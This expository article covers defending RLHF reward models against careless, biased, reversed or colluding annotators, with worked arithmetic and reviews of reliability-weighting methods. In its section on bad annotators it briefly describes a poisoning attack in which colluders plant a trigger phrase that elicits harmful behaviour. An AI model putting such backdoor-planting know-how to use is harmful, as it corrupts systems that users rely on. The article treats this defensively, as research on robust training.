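# Using a few trusted evaluators to protect reward models from unreliable feedback

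## How do reward models learn from people, and what do bad annotators do to them?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems using people's judgements of what the systems produce. It suits goals that are easier to recognise than to write down, such as a faithful summary or a helpful answer. Developers use human judgements to train a reward model, which scores an AI system's outputs or behaviour, and then use those scores to train the system. RLHF is well established, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write in the *International AI Safety Report*, but the feedback can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete.

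To protect a reward model from unreliable feedback, developers can collect most judgements from a large pool of annotators they know little about, and a small number from evaluators they trust. They then use the trusted judgements to help decide how much weight to give the others. The need for this depends on how annotators' answers are turned into rewards, and how careless or hostile answers affect that process.

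### From comparisons to a trained system

The basic unit of data is a comparison, in which an annotator picks the better of two outputs or behaviours. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed annotators a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better. They released 64,832 of these comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, collected comparisons faster by having annotators rank four to nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons.

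A comparison gives an order and no quantity. To get numbers out of it, the usual approach assumes that every output A has a reward R(A), and that annotators choose between two outputs with a probability that depends only on the difference in reward:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, named after the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry, who published their work on paired comparisons in 1952. Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 3 gives 95%, and a gap of −1 gives 27%. The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the probabilities.

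The reward model is usually a language model with an added output that produces a single number. For each comparison, the training loss is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the model's current score. The loss is small when the model already scores the chosen output well above the rejected one, and large when it has the order wrong. Each comparison pushes the chosen output's score up and the rejected one's down, with a force equal to the probability the model gave to the opposite answer. When annotators disagree about the same pair of outputs, A and B, the pushes balance when σ(r(A) − r(B)) equals the share of answers that favour A. Bad annotators do most of their damage by changing that share, which changes the gap between the scores that the model learns.

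The reward model then stands in for the annotators. The system produces an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the system so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the score for drifting from the original system, partly to keep the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. A simpler method, best-of-N, draws N outputs from the unchanged system and keeps the one with the highest score. The gains can be large. Annotators preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model that Ouyang and colleagues trained with human feedback to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

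Real annotators fit the formula fairly well. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) plotted how often their reward models at Anthropic predicted the annotators' choice against the difference in score. For models trained on helpfulness comparisons, the points lay close to the σ curve. But this check only compares scores with the annotators' choices, and a reward model can predict those choices very accurately even when the annotators are misguided.

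The formula also doesn't depend on who answered. *Active Teacher Selection for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2025 workshop paper, criticises this assumption of a single human teacher and gives each person a number β that multiplies the reward gap, so the probability for annotator k becomes σ(β_k(R(A) − R(B))). The paper only uses values of β from zero upwards. Allowing negative values as well makes β_k a general measure of reliability, which is positive if the answers follow the true reward, zero if they are random, and negative if they are systematically reversed.

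### Four kinds of bad annotator

A careless annotator answers without reading, or without paying attention, and has a reliability of zero. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that payment per example encourages people to cut corners, and that knowledge workers increasingly use chatbots to do their work. Asking annotators to explain their choices in writing is a weaker check than it sounds. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare pairs of answers and, on four of the twenty trials, showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They did not notice in 91% of these cases, and their justifications had the same length and timing as those for choices they had actually made.

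Other annotators try hard and judge well in general but are mistaken about a particular topic. The crowdworkers in Bai and colleagues' study, for example, often preferred answers with broken web links. No single β describes such a person, whose reliability may be high for recipes and negative for answers with citations. Effort does not always help either. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries.

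A systematically reversed annotator knows which output is better but reports the other one. This can result from malice or from misunderstanding the task. For example, Bai and colleagues ran two tasks with very similar screens, one asking for the more helpful answer and the other for the more harmful one. A careful annotator who confused the two would have submitted consistently reversed labels.

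Colluding annotators, who coordinate their answers, need not lie often. Casper and colleagues describe an attack in which an annotator prefers harmful behaviour whenever a trigger phrase appears and answers normally otherwise. Several people acting together could plant the same pattern more densely. Casper and colleagues were unsure how feasible this is with comparisons. The closest figure Bengio and colleagues report is for documents in a model's training data, where as few as 250 malicious ones can produce undesired behaviour in response to specific prompts.

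Someone who simply wants different things from an AI system does not fit any of these kinds, because disagreeing about values is not an error.

### Random errors weaken the signal, shared errors redirect it

Suppose two outputs have true rewards that differ by 1, so that good annotators choose the better one 73% of the time. If 30% of the annotators answer at random, the better output wins 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 66%, of the comparisons, and the reward model learns the gap that corresponds to 66%, which is about 0.67. If the same 30% instead give the opposite of the answer a good annotator would give, the better output wins 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.27, or 59%, and the learned gap falls to about 0.37.

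| Share of bad annotators | Fitted gap if they answer at random | Fitted gap if they answer in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| 70% | 0.28 | −0.37 |

When half of the annotators answer in reverse, the gap between the better and worse outputs' scores disappears, and when more than half do, the reward model scores the worse output higher. Random answers never reverse the order, because the better output keeps some lead as long as anyone answers properly. A reversed annotator does as much damage as two random ones, because each reversed answer cancels a good one, while a random answer adds nothing on average.

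The shares in this example are shares of answers. In Bai and colleagues' project, roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the early data, so one bad annotator among them would have supplied around 4% of the total.

Random answers also shrink large reward gaps by a greater proportion than small ones. If 30% of answers are random, even a vastly better output cannot win more than 85% of its comparisons, so no fitted gap can exceed 1.73. A true gap of 3 shrinks to about 1.5.

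More data repairs part of this damage. Random errors don't change which of two outputs annotators choose more often on average, so a developer can still recover the order with about twice as many comparisons if 30% of the answers are random, or about six times as many if 30% are reversed. In practice, when Stiennon and colleagues took the majority answer of three annotators, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. The largest reward model of Bai and colleagues learned from crowdworkers but agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

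Unlike other errors, those that annotators share don't shrink with more data, which only measures them more precisely. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers two equally good outputs where, in a fraction f of the answers, the probability of choosing the first is higher by δ. The first output then wins with probability 0.5 + fδ, however many answers are collected. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, it wins 53% of the time, and the reward model scores it about 0.12 higher than the second.

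Optimisation enlarges the effect of a small spurious lead in reward, such as 0.12. At the theoretical optimum of training with a drift penalty of strength λ, a spurious gap multiplies the odds of the favoured output by e^(gap/λ). Stiennon and colleagues used a strength of 0.05, for which a gap of 0.12 would multiply the odds by about eleven. Actual training can stop well short of that optimum, so the figure shows the direction of the effect and does not forecast its size. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that the gap comes from the strain on annotators who work under distressing conditions, and they present their numbers as illustrations. The same arithmetic applies to any bias that annotators share. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two familiar ones: longer answers look more helpful to annotators, and they prefer fluent wrong answers to correct ones.

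*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early project that shows this redirection, in which models were trained to summarise text for hired annotators. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the annotators liked summaries that copied sentences from the original, so the resulting model copied heavily, and its summaries seemed good to the annotators but fairly poor to the researchers. The 2019 paper warns against evaluating a model with the same people who trained it, since they will approve of whatever they taught it.

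Careless annotators can also err systematically. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found this pattern among inconsistent annotators in two RLHF datasets. Removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, which would be hard to explain if their answers were random.

### How often annotators and researchers disagree

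Researchers don't know the true rewards, so they can't count bad answers directly. The closest substitute is how often annotators' choices match those of the researchers who commissioned them. *Active Teacher Selection for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports disagreement rates of 23% to 37%, citing three projects.

The original papers support both ends of the 23% to 37% range. Stiennon and colleagues report 77% agreement, give or take 2 points, on a subset of comparisons, which leaves 23% disagreement. They estimate 73% agreement for the reward model's training data as a whole. Bai and colleagues report about 63% agreement, which leaves 37% disagreement. They call this agreement poor, and they had selected crowdworkers by spot-checking their writing rather than by measuring agreement. Ouyang and colleagues, whom the workshop paper also cites, instead measured how often annotators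 agreed with one another, and found rates of 72.6% in one group and 77.3% in another.

Agreement rates vary more widely in other studies. The participants Wu recruited matched the published labels of the Anthropic dataset only 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But better instructions can improve agreement considerably. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a dataset of safety judgements, reports that agreement between its researchers and annotators rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months, after the team had traced many of the disputes to overly simple criteria.

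These rates do not measure the share of bad annotators. Two faultless annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry formula on a pair with a gap of 1 agree only 61% of the time, since each independently picks the worse output 27% of the time. The researchers in the summarisation project agreed with each other 73% of the time, no more often than they agreed with their annotators. A rate of 63% may therefore result from bad annotators or from many close pairs.

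### What corrupted comparisons did to a reward model

To measure how wrong labels harm reward models, Wu swapped the chosen and rejected outputs in a random share of Anthropic's public comparisons and trained reward models on the result. The average score gap between chosen and rejected outputs fell by half when 16% of the labels were swapped for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 33% were swapped for one with 2 billion. With half of the labels swapped, selecting outputs by score was no better than selecting at random. But swapping 10% of the labels lowered the model's accuracy, which developers usually watch, by only 0.9 percentage points.

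The experiment has several limitations. The unswapped labels already contained whatever errors the original crowdworkers had made, so the true share of wrong labels was higher than the share swapped. The reward model trained on unswapped labels, rather than people, judged the selected outputs. Random swapping also imitates scattered reversed answers, so it provides little evidence about collusion. When Wu concentrated the swaps on the closest 30% of pairs, they nearly destroyed the signal, whereas the same number of swaps on clear-cut pairs left it largely intact.

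Random labels do less harm than swapped ones, as expected from the arithmetic. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half of the training labels with random ones lowered a reward model's average accuracy on a standard benchmark from 0.843 to 0.757, still far above chance.

### A few trusted evaluators, many pool annotators, one reward model

Some developers have long checked annotators against their own judgement. In the summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues judged some of the comparisons themselves and dismissed the annotators whose answers matched theirs least. But leaving the less accurate annotators' answers out of the training data did not improve the reward model. This makes sense if those annotators' reliability was low but above zero, because their answers still carried some information. Weighting answers by reliability is more promising than discarding annotators.

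Weighting annotators by reliability requires a standard to judge them against, and the annotator pool may not provide one, because reversing the reward and every annotator's reliability together explains the data equally well (the sign ambiguity). Current work tries to get this standard from a small amount of clean data. For instance, *CleanRM* (2026) combines a lot of noisy feedback with a little clean feedback and estimates, for each item, the chance that the recorded answer is wrong.

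In this design, a large pool of annotators of unknown reliability supplies most of the comparisons, and a few trusted evaluators supply a small set. The developer treats the trusted evaluators' judgements as the standard, though they may be wrong. One reward model learns from both sets, and the trusted set helps determine how much weight to give each part of the pool's feedback.

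## Why can't the annotators' own agreement show whom to trust?

Agreement shows which annotators answer alike, but not which of them are right. Careful annotators do tend to give the same answers to the same comparisons, while those who click at random agree with others only by chance. Several methods use this pattern to estimate each annotator's reliability without trusted judgements, and they can work very well when most annotators are honest. But annotators who are wrong in the same way also agree with one another, and a developer can't tell from the answers alone which group is wrong.

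### Estimating reliability from agreement

In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the classic method for estimating each annotator's error rates without knowing any correct answers. A developer who knew the true answers could score the annotators, and one who knew the annotators' reliability could make a good guess at the true answers, but the developer knows neither. Dawid and Skene's algorithm starts from a rough guess, then alternates between improving its estimate of the answers and its estimate of the annotators' reliability.

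*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for comparisons in which each annotator answers A, B or "tie". A natural starting guess is the most common answer. The algorithm then scores each annotator against the current guesses by estimating, for example, how often they say A, B or "tie" when the true answer is probably A. Next it recalculates the probability of each possible true answer, giving more weight to annotators with better scores. It repeats these two steps until the numbers settle. Each round makes the recorded answers at least as probable under the model as they were before. The result may still be only a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves it but a very different solution might be better.

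Suppose that Ana is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Caro 60%, and that their mistakes are independent. Ana prefers output B, while Ben and Caro prefer output A. A majority vote picks A. The weighted calculation instead multiplies the odds from each answer, which are 9 to 1 for B from Ana, 4 to 1 for A from Ben and 1.5 to 1 for A from Caro. The result is odds of 9 to 6 for B, or a probability of 60%, so Ana's answer outweighs the other two combined.

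The algorithm can find these accuracies because they determine how often each pair of annotators agrees. For an annotator who is right with probability q, let x = 2q − 1, which is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who guesses and −1 for someone who is always wrong. Annotators i and j then agree with probability (1 + x_i x_j)/2. Ana and Ben agree on 74% of comparisons, Ana and Caro on 58%, and Ben and Caro on 56%. These three rates give the size of every x but not its sign, because reversing all the signs leaves the products unchanged. Three annotators who were right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time would therefore agree with one another exactly as often. The algorithm finds the solution with the higher accuracies because it starts from the majority answer, which amounts to assuming that most annotators are usually right.

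Dawid and Skene's method also needs several people to judge the same comparison. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) point out in *REALM* that many projects on a fixed budget collect only one answer per item, which leaves nothing to aggregate.

### Learning rewards and reliabilities together

A reward model can get round the lack of repeated answers. It scores every output with the same function, so what it learns from one annotator's comparisons also changes its predictions about everyone else's. The joint model keeps the formula in which β_k multiplies the reward gap, and fits the rewards and the reliabilities to the answers at the same time:

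P(annotator k prefers A to B) = σ(β_k(R(A) − R(B)))

Even a weak annotator usually gets the obvious cases right. Someone with β_k = 0.5 chooses the better output 62% of the time when the gap is 1, and 95% of the time when it is 6. An older model, Crowd-BT, instead assumes that each annotator reports the opposite answer at a fixed rate, however obvious the comparison. According to *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), Crowd-BT also needs some comparisons with known answers to set its starting values.

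Each training step changes β_k in proportion to a sum over annotator k's comparisons:

Σ (y − σ(β_k Δ)) × Δ

Here y is 1 if the annotator chose A and 0 if they chose B, and Δ is the current reward gap R(A) − R(B). The sum is positive when the annotator picks the higher-scoring output more often than the current β_k predicts, and negative when they pick it less often. If an annotator answers at random, the sum pushes β_k towards zero on average. The formula therefore measures annotators against the current reward model, which is learning from those same annotators.

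### Reversed rewards fit equally well

Suppose training has found rewards and reliabilities that fit the answers. Now replace every reward R with −R and every β_k with −β_k. For any comparison,

(−β_k)(−R(A) − (−R(B))) = β_k(R(A) − R(B))

The minus signs cancel, σ receives the same number as before, and every probability stays the same. This is the sign ambiguity.

Suppose three annotators choose A over B 73%, 73% and 27% of the time. Two explanations fit these percentages equally well. A's reward may be higher by 1, with the first two annotators honest and the third answering in reverse. Or B's reward may be higher by 1, with the third honest and the first two answering in reverse. Collecting a million more answers would measure the percentages more precisely but wouldn't favour either explanation. A system trained on the wrong one will learn to produce the outputs that people should like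 least.

The model has two other ambiguities, both harmless. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the model's predictions unchanged, as in plain Bradley–Terry, and so does doubling every reward while halving every β_k. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, remove the second ambiguity by dividing every reliability by the largest one in absolute value. They prove that only the constant and the sign then remain undetermined, provided that comparisons link all the behaviours to one another and that shared comparisons link all the annotators with non-zero reliability.

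Some papers remove the ambiguity by forbidding negative reliabilities, but this relies on honest annotators outnumbering reversed ones. The restriction rules out the reversed solution if nobody in the pool answers in reverse. But if reversed annotators outnumber honest ones, a model without negative values fits best when it treats the reversed answers as the truth and gives the honest annotators a reliability of zero.

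### Dishonest annotators can copy honest ones

The sign ambiguity leaves the developer with two candidates, the true reward and its opposite, and deliberate deception can create more. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) consider a pool of raters in which a fraction α is reliable and the others may do anything, including colluding with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave. If α is below one half, the unreliable raters can rate the items exactly as reliable raters would if the items were randomly shuffled.

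Suppose a pool of 100 annotators has 40 who are honest, 40 who collude, and 20 who answer at random. The colluders secretly agree to shuffle their ratings, giving item 1 the rating an honest person would give item 7, item 2 the rating for item 12, and so on. They also make as many mistakes as the honest annotators. Members of each of these two groups then agree with one another equally often, and because the groups are the same size, an algorithm given only the ratings cannot tell which one is honest. Steinhardt and colleagues conclude that the developer can only tell them apart by supplying ratings of their own.

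A smaller honest fraction α leaves room for more false groups as large as the honest one. At α = 0.2, the pool can hold five groups of equal size, four of them false. When α is above one half, the honest group is always the largest, so size alone identifies it.

Reversal is one particular shuffle, which swaps the best items with the worst. Negative reliabilities handle it but help little against shuffles in general, because a randomly shuffled ranking has no consistent positive or negative relation to the true one.

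The argument describes the worst case, in which the unreliable annotators coordinate. Careless annotators don't, and if 80% of a pool merely guess, the honest 20% can still be identified because they are the only people who agree. The argument also assumes that the algorithm sees only the annotators' answers. An algorithm that reads the outputs might notice that one group consistently favours gibberish, but it would then be relying on knowledge from outside those answers.

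### Three honest annotators against one, and one against three

Hosseini and colleagues tested how much the joint model depends on the majority of annotators. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, fits the model with a signed reliability for each annotator, so it can use an annotator's answers, ignore them or reverse them. It was built for preference-based reinforcement learning, in which the reward model learns from people's comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, usually a robot's.

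TriTrust-PBRL's main safeguard is to start with a reward of zero for every behaviour and the same positive reliability for every annotator. All the reward gaps are then zero, so the first step leaves the reliabilities unchanged and is an ordinary Bradley–Terry update that weights every answer equally. If honest answers outnumber reversed ones, they push the reward in the right direction. Once the reward model has a rough ranking, annotators who agree with it gain reliability. The reliability of those who contradict it falls and eventually turns negative, so their reversed answers start to reinforce the same ranking.

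Two other techniques keep this process stable. When the method updates the reward, it gives less weight to annotators whose reliability is near zero, so that random answers stop interfering sooner. It also holds the reliabilities fixed while it updates the reward, and vice versa, which prevents the weights from distorting the estimates.

Hosseini and colleagues simulated both the rewards and the annotators so they could check the outcome against a known truth. They generated 500 artificial behaviours and had four annotators judge 256 pairs each, with no pair shared between annotators. Honest annotators had a reliability of 1, random ones 0 and reversed ones −1. The researchers counted a run as correct if the learned reward's correlation with the true reward was above 0.5. For comparison, they also started training from large random rewards.

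| Annotators | Correct runs out of 200, large random start | Correct runs out of 200, zero start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 honest, 1 random | 18% | 100% |
| 3 honest, 1 reversed | 36% | 100% |
| 1 honest, 3 reversed | 62.5% | 0% |

With three honest annotators and one reversed, the zero start found the right reward every time. Estimated reliability averaged 0.84 for the honest annotators and −0.84 for the reversed one. With one honest annotator and three reversed, it found the opposite reward every time. This failure is hard to spot because the estimates look as orderly as in a successful run, with three annotators who appear trustworthy and one who appears reversed.

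The large random start did worse with an honest majority because the reward model already had an arbitrary ranking before receiving any answers. Annotators who happened to agree with that ranking were rated more reliable, and the process then made the ranking permanent. Its 62.5% with a reversed majority doesn't show better judgement, because a developer couldn't know which runs were correct. Small random starts were much safer. With an honest majority, at least 92% of runs were correct when the typical initial gap was no more than 0.5, roughly what a standard neural network starts with.

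Hosseini and colleagues then simulated ten annotators in all 66 possible mixtures of honest, random and reversed, with 100 runs for each. When honest annotators outnumbered reversed ones, the zero start found the right reward in about 99% of runs on average. When the two were equal in number, the results were close to chance, and when reversed annotators outnumbered honest ones, the zero start learned the opposite reward. Random annotators hardly changed this pattern, though many of them could make the results less clear-cut near a tie.

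In these simulations, the honest-majority condition means that honest annotators must outnumber reversed ones, so they can make up less than half of the pool if most of the others guess. If dishonest annotators coordinate a shuffle, honest annotators must make up more than half of the pool. Each simulated annotator supplied the same number of answers, but in a real project a few prolific annotators could decide the direction, because the first training step adds up comparisons.

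With milder corruption, the zero start was correct in every run. These pools had three honest annotators and a fourth who either had a reliability of −0.5 or −0.25 or reversed only a quarter or half of their answers. TriTrust-PBRL reversed the answers of consistent opponents in proportion to how strongly they opposed the honest annotators, and it largely ignored the erratic ones.

The advantage also held in training simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, and one of the four annotators answered in reverse. A robot trained with TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for one trained on the true reward. PEBBLE, a standard method that weights all answers equally, stayed near zero. RIME, which is meant to filter out wrong comparisons, reached about half of TriTrust-PBRL's success rate, although it was designed for scattered errors rather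 than an annotator who consistently answers in reverse.

All these annotators were simulated with the same formula that the method assumes. The robot experiments, like the artificial ones, gave each annotator separate pairs, so the proof that only the sign is undetermined doesn't apply to them. The shared reward model linked the annotators well enough in practice, but it may not do so with other data.

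### Real annotators and two-option questions

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested a related method, REALM, with human annotators. REALM trains a language model on classification labels, such as whether a comment is a personal attack, and learns one reliability per annotator without any check items. It assumes that an annotator either gives the answer the model would give or picks one of the K options at random:

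P(annotator gives label y) = β × P_model(y) + (1 − β)/K

This β lies between 0 and 1, so REALM can ignore annotators but cannot reverse their answers.

On a set of Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had checked for personal attacks, REALM raised the accuracy of a 250-million-parameter model from 84.7% to 92.4% using one label per comment. With all the labels for each comment, REALM reached 93.5%, against 91.6% for Dawid and Skene's method and 84.9% for majority voting. Training on correct labels gave 96.3%. But Ghiasvand and colleagues had deliberately chosen the 150 annotators who agreed least with the correct labels and the 150 who agreed most. Reliability estimates are useful only when annotators differ in reliability, and REALM made almost no difference on another dataset, whose annotators were trained raters of similar quality.

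In further tests with simulated annotators on five sets of multiple-choice questions, REALM beat ordinary training in 152 of 162 configurations, by 5 percentage points on average. On questions with three or more options, it estimated the reliability of annotators who were right 90% of the time at between 0.81 and 0.99. On PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physical tasks, its estimates for equally accurate annotators were only 0.28 to 0.44. The correct value under REALM's formula would be 0.8, because an annotator who answers 80% of the questions correctly and guesses on the other 20% gets half of those guesses right, for 90% overall.

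Annotators' reliability is hard to estimate when a question has only two options, because there is only one wrong answer. If 70% of answers favour A, the annotators may all be following a model that is 70% sure of A. Equally, the model may be certain of A, with the annotators following it 40% of the time and guessing otherwise. More options make guessing easier to distinguish from genuine confusion, because guesses spread evenly over all the wrong answers, while confusion tends to produce plausible ones. Reward models usually face the harder case, since most comparisons have two options. However, REALM still ranked the PIQA annotators in the right order, and the attack labels also had two options, so poor estimates of reliability can evidently still be good enough to improve training.

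One result on PIQA also seems to contradict the honest-majority condition. In that configuration, one annotator was right 90% of the time and the other two only 10% of the time. On a question with two options, being right 10% of the time is close to systematic reversal, though Ghiasvand and colleagues describe these two annotators as near-random. With ordinary training, their largest model followed the reversed majority and reached 26% accuracy. With REALM it reached 76%, nearly matching the 78% from correct labels.

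Most likely, the language model already favoured the right answers because of its earlier training, though the paper does not test this explanation. The honest annotator would then have looked reliable from the start, and REALM would have discounted the others before they could mislead the model. An experiment that varied how fast REALM adjusted its reliability estimates is consistent with this explanation. With slow adjustment, a smaller model ended up at 41% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing. With fast adjustment, it reached 66%. A developer would need some correct answers to know which setting had worked.

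What the model already knows can therefore show which annotators to trust when their answers alone do not. This is encouraging for questions of common sense, but less so for judgements that developers ask people to make precisely because the model is unsure or mistaken.

### Methods for language models

Huang and colleagues apply Dawid and Skene's procedure to language-model feedback. Their method, RGPO, infers the better answer for each comparison, drops probable ties, and gives more weight in training to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree. It builds on techniques such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which train the language model directly on the comparisons, so it has no separate reward model.

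The experiments used two public datasets with several judgements per comparison and measured how often the trained models beat versions of GPT-4 on two benchmarks. RGPO improved 32 of the 36 results, and 15 of those improvements were statistically significant. Many of the gains were small. With DPO and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, the win rate on the harder benchmark rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The largest gains came with a training technique that had been unstable on one of the datasets.

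Most of the annotators with very low scores had judged too few comparisons for a stable estimate. The other dataset didn't record who gave each answer, so Huang and colleagues used each answer's position in the list as a stand-in for the annotator's identity. RGPO also labelled far more comparisons as ties than simple averaging did, 29% against 12% on the dataset with real identities. Some of its benefit may come from leaving out doubtful comparisons, although removing those that annotators had marked as uncertain helped less.

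RE-PO (2026), as Hosseini and colleagues describe it, estimates each annotator's reliability together with the chance that each label is correct, and uses both to weight training. RAPL (2025) estimates the reliability of single judgements rather than of people. Crowd-PrefRL, a method for reinforcement learning, has every annotator judge every pair, which provides more data on agreement but costs more.

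Shejole and colleagues fitted the joint model to about 250,000 human judgements of which of two faces looked older, and checked the results against the people's real ages. The joint model ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, against 79.01% for plain Bradley–Terry. The dataset's creators had already removed annotators who failed on pairs with large age differences, which probably left little room for improvement. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers and saboteurs, the joint model performed much better than plain Bradley–Terry. The added annotators never made up more than 44.4% of the pool.

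### What an honest majority makes possible

Where the honest-majority condition holds, the developer can use these methods without trusted evaluators or check items, and needs only a record of who gave which answer. The joint model works even if every comparison has a single answer. Annotators who consistently answer in reverse also become useful, because their answers are as informative as those of annotators who are consistently right.

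Hosseini and colleagues saw this last effect when they trained a simulated robot to walk using five annotators and 500 comparisons. The robot scored 263 with two honest annotators and three who answered at random, and 533 when one of the random annotators answered in reverse instead. The same substitution helped in three of the four pairs of annotator mixtures they could compare, but the advantage had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

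In ordinary pools of annotators, reversed answers are probably a minority overall. In most projects that checked, annotators agreed with researchers on clearly more than half of the comparisons, which would be unlikely if most answers were reversed. Completely reversing the reward would take an organised attack, or instructions so confusing that most people answered the wrong question.

The greater danger is a majority that is usually right but wrong about something specific, like the crowdworkers who preferred answers with broken web links. If a careful annotator had checked the links and disagreed, every method that relies on agreement would have treated the disagreement as evidence that the annotator was unreliable. Ghiasvand and colleagues let reliability vary between tasks, but the majority on each task still determines what counts as reliable. Having someone known to be careful check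 the links in a few comparisons could expose the mistake.

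## How do trusted judgements anchor the estimate of everyone else's reliability?

Trusted judgements give the developer a standard from outside the pool of annotators for judging their reliability. Once a trusted evaluator has checked the links in a few answers, the developer can compare each annotator with that evaluator instead of with the other annotators. If most annotators like answers with broken links, they then no longer decide who counts as reliable.

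Developers can use the trusted set in four ways. They can dismiss annotators who do badly on check items, or weight each annotator by their score on those items. They can build the trusted judgements into the joint model, which learns rewards and reliabilities together. Or they can keep the trusted set out of training, train several reward models on the pool's answers, and choose the one that agrees best with the trusted evaluators.

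### Dismissing annotators who fail a test

To screen a pool of annotators, the developer mixes check items in with the ordinary comparisons, counts how often each annotator agrees with the trusted evaluator on those items, and drops everyone below a pass mark. OpenAI's summarisation team and the team behind the face-age dataset both screened their annotators in roughly this way. Anthropic spot-checked crowdworkers' writing, which gave weaker evidence of how well they compare answers.

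Suppose the pass mark is 14 out of 20. An annotator's chance of passing depends on how often he or she agrees with the trusted evaluator in the long run:

| Long-run agreement with the trusted evaluator | Chance of scoring 14 or more out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 6% |
| 60% | 25% |
| 70% | 61% |
| 73% | 72% |
| 80% | 91% |

The test catches nearly all the guessers, but it also rejects many good annotators when the comparisons are close. The researchers in the summarisation project agreed with one another 73% of the time, so this pass mark would reject 28% of annotators who were as good as the researchers. Lowering it to 12 would pass 94% of them, but also a quarter of the guessers.

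A pass mark also discards information. It gives an annotator who scores 14 the same weight as one who scores 20, and it excludes one who scores 5, although that person's answers would be useful if reversed.

Screening is most useful early in a project, while the developer can still act on the results. A score near zero suggests that someone has misread the instructions, which a short conversation can fix. But *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) argues that hands-on quality control becomes harder and less cost-effective as datasets grow, and that large projects need algorithms to combine and correct the answers automatically.

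### Turning scores into weights

An algorithm can use the whole score instead of a pass or a fail. Before seeing any check items, the developer might treat every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If an annotator then agrees with the trusted evaluator on s of t check items, the estimated accuracy is

p = (s + 1)/(t + 2)

and the weight of that annotator's answers is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

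Someone who agrees on 14 of 20 check items has an estimated accuracy of 15/22, or 68%, and a weight of 0.76. Someone who agrees on 5 of 20 has an estimated accuracy of 6/22, or 27%, and a weight of −0.98. Agreeing on 10 of 20 gives a weight of zero.

To combine several answers to one comparison, the developer adds the weights of the annotators who chose A and subtracts the weights of those who chose B. The weights are logarithms because the odds from independent annotators multiply. If the annotator who scored 14 picks A, that adds 0.76 to the total for A. If the annotator who scored 5 picks B, subtracting their weight of -0.98 adds 0.98, so the annotator who is usually wrong contributes more. The total of 1.74 corresponds to odds of 5.7 to 1 in favor of A, or a probability of 85%.

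*Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (Bary, Godelaine and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to estimate accuracy, and also to determine when to stop asking experts. The system consults two experts about each case, calculates the probability of the leading label, and asks another expert only if that probability is below a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, two annotators who each scored 14 out of 20 would not be enough even if they agreed, because the probability would be only 82%. A third annotator with the same score who agreed would raise it to 91%. On three datasets, the system needed up to 50% fewer answers than a version without this stopping rule, at comparable accuracy.

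Bary and colleagues' system, however, measures each expert against labels it inferred from the same group of experts. Without trusted judgements as an anchor, it has the same weaknesses as any method that relies on agreement. A developer could replace the inferred labels with trusted ones and leave the rest of the method unchanged.

A single accuracy figure per annotator can hide useful detail. Suppose an annotator favours whichever output appears first, choosing it 95% of the time when it is better and 55% of the time when it is worse. The annotator is right 70% of the time overall, which would give any answer odds of 2.3 to 1 of being correct. But an answer of "second" deserves odds of 9 to 1, and "first" only 1.7 to 1. The Dawid–Skene model can represent this difference because, as Ibrahim and colleagues explain, it gives each annotator a table with the probability of every answer for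 every true answer. Estimating this table takes more check items, so Bary and colleagues use one number per expert.

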